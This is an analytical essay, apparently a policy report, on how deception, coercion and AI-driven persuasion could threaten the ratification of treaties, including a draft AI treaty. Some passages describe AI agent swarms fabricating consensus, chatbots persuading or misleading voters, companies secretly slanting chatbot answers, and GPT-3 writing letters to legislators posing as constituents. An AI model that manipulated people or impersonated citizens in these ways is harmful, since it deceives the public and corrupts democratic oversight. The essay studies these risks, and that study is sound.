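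The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the survey, while videos would keep only 1 per cent of their effect, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave. If videos kept 14 per cent, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 for each voter persuaded. Newer chatbots are probably more persuasive than the ones in this study, but that doesn't make people more willing to start talking to them.

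Most evidence suggests that ordinary campaigns have small persuasive effects. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which covered 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. A 2020 study by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, based on 59 experiments, found that political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to have similarly small effects, because most people will continue to pay little attention to political news.

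Elections may be a poor guide to votes on treaties, however. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, but few have a settled view of an obscure agreement, so a message about it could sway them more.

### How many people a campaign must reach

Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on a treaty, and its opponents need another half a percentage point of the vote. They have to move 50,000 people from Yes to No. If a conversation has a 5-point effect, then out of every 100 people who have one, five more vote No than otherwise would. The opponents therefore need conversations with a million people, or one voter in ten.

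| Effect among those reached | Share of voters to reach | Conversations needed | People who must see an advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 3.8% | 385,000 | 43 million |
| 5 points | 10% | 1 million | 113 million |
| 1 point | 50% | 5 million | 565 million |

The last column uses the rate from the social media trial, one conversation for every 113 people. Even with the largest effect, the campaign would need an audience more than four times the size of the electorate. Changing the result of a closer vote would take fewer conversations. In Colombia in 2016, where 27,826 switches would have reversed the result, a 5-point effect would have required about 557,000 conversations, equal to 4 per cent of the valid votes cast.

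These calculations assume that the campaign has to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the debaters study that the companies behind the chatbots decide which positions the chatbots will argue for. If 30 per cent of voters asked such a chatbot about a treaty and its answers raised the No vote among them by 2 points, the overall No vote would rise by 0.6 points without any advertising. There is no evidence that any AI company has slanted its chatbot's answers about an agreement. A company that did so secretly would fail the deception test, but outsiders might struggle to prove intent, since models also pick up political leanings by accident.

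### Warnings about coordinated AI agents

AI could also make an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that "swarms" of AI agents could coordinate on their own to infiltrate online communities and fabricate a consensus. The paper appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes agents that, unlike older automated accounts, would adjust to feedback in real time across thousands of accounts. People who think everyone around them opposes a treaty may come to oppose it too, or keep quiet about supporting it.

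The article is a policy argument, not an experiment. The persuasion experiments do not test its main claim either, because each participant talked to one partner and saw no crowd. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. But most of the known attempts to simulate popular support or independent reporting, such as the accounts run from China and the machine-written American news site, seem to have attracted little attention.

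Even so, 79 per cent of AI researchers in a survey cited by *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, were seriously concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. AI researchers are good judges of what the systems can produce, but not necessarily of how voters will react. The warning about swarms is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much a fake majority made up of AI agents would change a vote.

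### Eighteen million fake comments

Faking public support did not require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and Arbel (2021) reports that an investigation by the New York Attorney General found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

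Both sides submitted fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 8.5 million to a pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies, and about 7.7 million to one college student in California who opposed repeal. The companies had hired marketing firms to sign up supporters, and some of those firms submitted comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, but the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud.

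Impersonating millions of people plainly fails the deception test. The broadband companies may not have known about the impersonation, but the Attorney General found that they had disguised a paid campaign as spontaneous support, which is enough to fail the test. The evidence is unusually good because investigators obtained internal e-mails, invoices and bank records, but it became public only in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal.

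The comments probably didn't decide anything. American agencies are supposed to judge public comments by their arguments rather than by how many there are, and the FCC had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived. Legislators, however, do count letters. The same operation sent half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021).

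### AI-written letters to state legislators

The fake comments were easy to spot because only 6 per cent were unique and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total. A language model can word every letter differently. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would notice that such letters were machine-written. They describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings.

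In 2020 researchers had students write letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and gave the letters to GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, as examples. They then sent 32,398 e-mails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Reply rates differed by 2 per cent overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health, while GPT-3's letters got slightly fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

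Some legislators did recognize GPT-3's letters as fake. One letter opened with a "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father. GPT-3 is now a very old system, and newer ones rarely make that kind of mistake. Other legislators represented districts so small that they could spot a fake by the surname.

The experiment has two main limits. The human-written letters were not from real constituents either, so it tested whether offices could detect machine-written text, not whether they could recognise an impostor. Replies also don't show that the letters influenced votes, since an office may answer a letter politely and then disregard it.

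### Why legislators may be a cheaper target than voters

In the referendum example, the opponents had to change 50,000 votes, but in the US Senate 34 votes block a treaty, and usually only a few senators are undecided. Opponents can reach those senators by mail, which staff read as part of their job, without having to persuade anyone to talk to a chatbot. On a subject that pollsters ignore, letters may be a senator's main evidence of what voters at home think.

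Half a million letters spread evenly over the 535 members of Congress would be about 930 each, nearly as many as the roughly 1,000 that Jeff Sessions received against the disability convention.

It is easy to exaggerate how cheaply fake letters could sway a treaty vote. Sessions opposed the convention anyway, and senators also listen to their party, donors and advisers. None of these studies shows that a fake letter has changed a vote on a treaty. A senator who discovers the fraud may also turn against the side that benefited. But in a close vote, swaying one or two hesitant senators could change the outcome.

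### When legislators stop trusting their mail

Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and rely more on polls and public meetings. These measure different things from mail, which used to show how many people cared enough to write. A poll on an unfamiliar treaty mostly records opinions that people form when asked, and public meetings over-represent people with free evenings.

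Software could help only a little with sorting the mail. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that are close to 90 per cent accurate. Suppose one catches 90 per cent of machine-written letters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 100 letters out of 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 written by people, so half of its flags are wrong. A machine-written letter may also be genuine, because many constituents now ask a chatbot to help with their spelling or to write the whole letter.

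The reverse problem, in which real constituents write at a chatbot's urging, is harder to solve. The petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could persuade people who already dislike a treaty to write to their senators. Their letters would come from real addresses, even if the chatbot had misled them about what the treaty says.

A senator who responds by ignoring all mail loses the genuine letters along with the fake ones, which is the same mistake made by the voters who ignored every report of cheating in the earlier calculation. Distrust also gives legislators an excuse to dismiss an angry but genuine campaign as the work of bots. Companies and large campaign groups would lose little, because they can send a lobbyist. The harm would fall mainly on people who have no lobbyist and live too far from the senator's office to visit.

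## How agreements have been protected and what the protections cost

Governments and treaty drafters have found ways to get agreements through despite deception, threats and blocking. Most of these methods also weaken honest opponents by taking away a chance to stop an agreement they dislike.

### A second route to approval

After referendums failed to support their agreements, Colombia renegotiated the text, the Netherlands obtained a clarifying statement from EU leaders, and Macedonia treated the vote as advisory. All three legislatures then approved the agreements.

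Critics can object that these governments overrode their voters. The objection is weakest for Colombia, which changed its agreement in response to the vote. But the changes did not satisfy the No campaign, and Álvaro Uribe's party walked out of the votes in Congress. In 2018 Colombians elected Uribe's candidate, Iván Duque, as president. He tried and failed to change the law on the special court for wartime crimes, but for four years the agreement depended on a president who had campaigned against it.

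In 2005, 55 per cent of French voters rejected the EU's draft constitution. Much of its content came back in the Lisbon Treaty, which the French parliament approved in 2008 without another referendum. Opponents of the EU have cited this ever since as proof that voting changes nothing.

Evidence of deception does not fully answer the objection. A government can use a second route just as easily after an honest defeat, and it is usually the losing government that claims the campaign was dishonest. The government has a better case if it announced beforehand that the vote was advisory, or if it changed the text to meet voters' objections. Holding a second referendum, as Denmark and Ireland did, respects voters more, but it gives a dishonest campaign another chance.

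### Treaties that are easier to enter

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. The Paris Agreement on climate change instead required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. By the figures used for that count, China produced about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so the agreement could have entered into force even if neither had ratified it. It entered into force less than eleven months after it was adopted.

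This formula would work less well for AI if the drafters replaced emissions with computing power, which is more concentrated. Any country with more than 45 per cent of the total could block the treaty alone, even if the text did not name that country.

A low threshold can also produce a treaty without the countries that matter. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications and entered into force in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

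Provisional application lets governments apply a treaty before they have ratified it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade worked this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The EU was already applying most of its agreement with Ukraine when the Dutch voted on it, so the No vote did not interrupt trade. Opponents gain less from delaying a treaty that already applies, but they can fairly complain that voters are deciding on something that has already happened. Governments also risk being held to a treaty they never ratify. Russia applied an energy treaty provisionally from 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal held Russia bound by the treaty and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

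American presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually withdraw from it unilaterally. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority in 2016. Donald Trump took the country out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

Senate approval does not make a treaty permanent. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations. The two-thirds rule probably helps mainly by forcing a president to win support from the other party, which may later be in power.

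### Endorsements from sceptics

Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 gave rise to the idea that a hawk, a leader known for toughness, can make peace more easily than a dove. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) agree that dovish presidents have a credibility gap on arms control treaties, because people expect a dove to favour reducing weapons whether or not a treaty is safe. But they argue that a dove can overcome it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators.

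An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all proposed treaties are safe. A dovish president supports 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, so the president's support raises a voter's confidence that a treaty is safe from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. A sceptical senator supports 60 per cent of the safe treaties and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, so the senator's support alone raises that confidence from 50 per cent to 86 per cent.

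The sceptic may want something in return for support. The mathematical model in Kreps and colleagues includes such side payments, which are concessions a dovish president makes on other matters. In 2010, while seeking Republican votes for the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Jon Kyl, the senator he had tried hardest to win over, voted no.

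Side payments can also make the endorsement less informative. If concessions led the senator in the example to support 80 per cent of safe treaties and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, the endorsement would raise confidence that a treaty is safe to only 67 per cent.

### Warning people before they hear a false claim

Psychologists have tested whether warning people about a false claim beforehand helps them resist it. In a 2017 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants also saw a misleading petition that denied this agreement. A short general warning about such tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed warning about the petition preserved about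 two-thirds.

The effect seems to be smaller outside the laboratory. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements and reported in 2022 that viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising a technique. They questioned viewers within a day, so the result is little evidence of how long the improvement lasts.

In 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues measured how long people resist misinformation after playing a game that teaches how fake news works. Players kept their resistance for at least three months if the researchers tested them regularly, but it faded within about two months if they did not. A single warning when governments sign a treaty would therefore do little to protect a vote two years later.

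A warning can also make people distrust true reports. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with such games in 2023 and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, not better at telling true from false. If warnings about a treaty had the same effect, voters might dismiss a true report that the partner was cheating.

A correction is easier and safer to make when it can cite the text, as with the pandemic agreement's clause on lockdowns. None of these experiments measured votes on a treaty, so the size of the benefit for such votes is unknown.

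### When "sabotage" becomes an accusation against critics

A government can silence honest critics by calling them saboteurs, and some have done something similar. Georgia passed a law in 2024 that makes organisations register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" if more than a fifth of their money comes from abroad. Many of those organisations monitor elections or fight corruption. A similar law during a treaty debate could discredit a group because of its funding, even if no one had shown that anything it said was false.

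The objection is serious because proof that a speaker lied often emerges years later, so an accusation made while parliament is still debating is mostly guesswork about motive.

Even a justified accusation can harm people who did nothing wrong. Colombians had many reasons to vote No, but the campaign manager's interview gave their opponents an excuse to treat every No voter as a dupe.

Supporters can still correct false claims without saying anything about the people who made them. Someone who feared that the disability convention would let officials take children from their parents needed to see Article 23, which forbids it. Threats are different, because police can investigate a petrol bomb without judging anyone's opinion of the treaty.

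### Secret votes and police protection

A secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether a threat changed a legislator's vote. In Skopje, 71 members had declared their support and 80 voted yes. A secret ballot would have hidden which of the other 49 members cast the nine additional votes. It would also have made trading an amnesty for votes harder, since the government could not have checked how each member voted.

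A secret vote on a treaty would prevent voters from checking what their representatives did. Italy's Chamber of Deputies long took its final votes on bills in secret, and members of the governing parties used the secrecy to defeat their own governments. Parliament restricted the practice in 1988. The US Constitution lets one-fifth of the senators present demand a recorded vote, so opponents of a treaty could easily prevent a secret one.

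Secret voting at the International Maritime Organization would have protected small states from American penalties, but it would also have hidden their governments' votes from their own citizens.

Police protection lets the vote stay public. It is practical for 80 legislators but not for thousands of campaigners, and it may make members dependent on a ministry that wants them to vote a certain way. A parliament with its own security service would avoid that problem.

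### The EU's law against economic coercion

In 2023, the EU adopted a law for responding to foreign governments that use trade to force a political decision. The immediate reason was China's informal retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. The European Commission's *New tool to enable EU to withstand economic coercion enters into force* describes the law as mainly a deterrent, backed by tariffs and restrictions on trade in services.

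The EU has never used it. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that resisted an American takeover of Greenland. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) reports that six of them were EU members, and that the tariffs would have started at 10 per cent in February and risen to 25 per cent in June. The European Parliament asked for the instrument to be used, but the EU chose to negotiate and Trump backed down, according to Denar, a Macedonian news site relaying Politico. The possibility of retaliation may have helped, or it may have made no difference.

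The American threats over the shipping framework also look like the kind of pressure the law covers, since they included port fees meant to change how governments voted. The EU did not use the law then either.

Voting rules explain part of this record. Before the EU can retaliate, at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of its population, must agree that coercion has taken place. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from November 2026, counted 27 public cases of economic coercion against member states since 2016, none of which directly affected more than seven states. Even if all seven voted to recognise the coercion, they would need votes from at least eight governments that had not been targeted and might fear becoming targets.

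GTPO proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control of retaliation. France and Germany have suggested a faster instrument that would let the Commission act unless a qualified majority stopped it. If ten governments wanted to respond, five were opposed and twelve preferred not to choose, the EU would respond under the Franco-German rule but not under the present one. Silence would count as consent, as it does with tacit acceptance. The Commission plans to present a proposal on 9 December.

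*Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the existing instrument is powerful enough and that the real constraint is political. If this is right, a faster procedure may only bring governments sooner to a decision they are afraid to make. But changing the default would help with governments that are merely hesitant.

Retaliation would raise prices for European companies and consumers, and it could start a trade war. It also does not help a small state outside the EU. In a dispute over AI, Europe could at least withhold the machines that produce the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

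### Inspections as an answer to claims of cheating

Inspection can clear an honest partner of a false accusation. In the earlier worked example, reports of cheating named 170 honest partners and 120 cheats, and voters rejected them all. Suppose inspectors clear nine in ten of the honest partners but also wrongly clear three in ten of the cheats. They clear 153 honest partners and 36 cheats, so a cleared partner is 81 per cent likely to be honest. That is above the voters' threshold of 75 per cent, so they ratify agreements with all the cleared partners, including the 36 cheats.

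Opponents of a treaty make their accusations while parliaments are considering it, but inspectors usually have no right of entry until it is in force. Governments that wanted to use inspections to answer these accusations during ratification would have to start them earlier, under a separate arrangement.

A draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, deals with part of this problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline how the United States and China would exchange information and test ways of verifying chip use before the full agreement took effect. Each country's intelligence services would also make a first estimate of where the other's chips are.

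Once in force, the agreement would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be moved into monitored facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve larger training runs on site.

The rule on suspected secret sites is much weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the agreement, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

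If an accused country vetoed an inspection, a suspicious government could still use satellites, informants and routine monitoring. But refusing would look like guilt, even if the country was only protecting military secrets. An opponent could exploit this by making a false accusation about a site that no government would open to inspectors.

### Getting into and out of a draft AI treaty

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes all fifteen articles of the draft, and none covers signature, ratification or entry into force. This omission matters in practice. For example, models trained before the agreement enters into force fall under a stricter limit on further training, so companies would need to know the date. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, acknowledges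 that its authors are not well versed in international law.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), included an article on signature, ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, and opened the treaty to every state. But it left the agency that would enforce the treaty to later negotiations. The unfinished annex to the pandemic agreement shows how one postponed question can delay a whole agreement, and the MIRI draft also leaves many details to annexes.

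Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to any agreement. That is far fewer required parties than 44, but losing either would make the agreement fail. A public campaign would probably concentrate on the US Senate, since China's legislature rarely defies the country's leaders. The drafters could reduce this risk by starting with joint declarations and information exchanges that need no Senate vote, though these would also be the easiest parts to abandon.

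Withdrawal involves a harder choice. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. It could still face sanctions or even military action if it then tried to build superintelligence. The draft includes these barriers because one departure might restart the race. But a senator could truthfully say that the country would be giving up the means to resume its AI programme.

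Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice instead. This is fairly short but not unusual, since 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had a notice period of four months or less. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave a year's notice when a rival started building one could still have eight months to wait when it was finished. The MIRI draft deals with this threat by stopping the outsider instead of letting the member leave.

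Finke also suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. This might reassure legislators who would reject a permanent limit. But he notes that fixed terms generally give companies and other interested groups an opportunity to influence the decision on renewal. Opponents who had failed to stop ratification could use it to try again.

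The MIRI draft avoids that risk by having no end date, but its amendment rules would give opponents a strong argument about sovereignty. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed, even for countries without a seat on it. The shipping rules offer more protection because they at least let a government object to an amendment. The American seat would presumably belong to the president's representative, so the executive could accept new obligations without returning to the Senate. Senators could make ratification conditional on Senate approval of every amendment, but the agreement would then be slower to adapt, and 34 senators could block each change.
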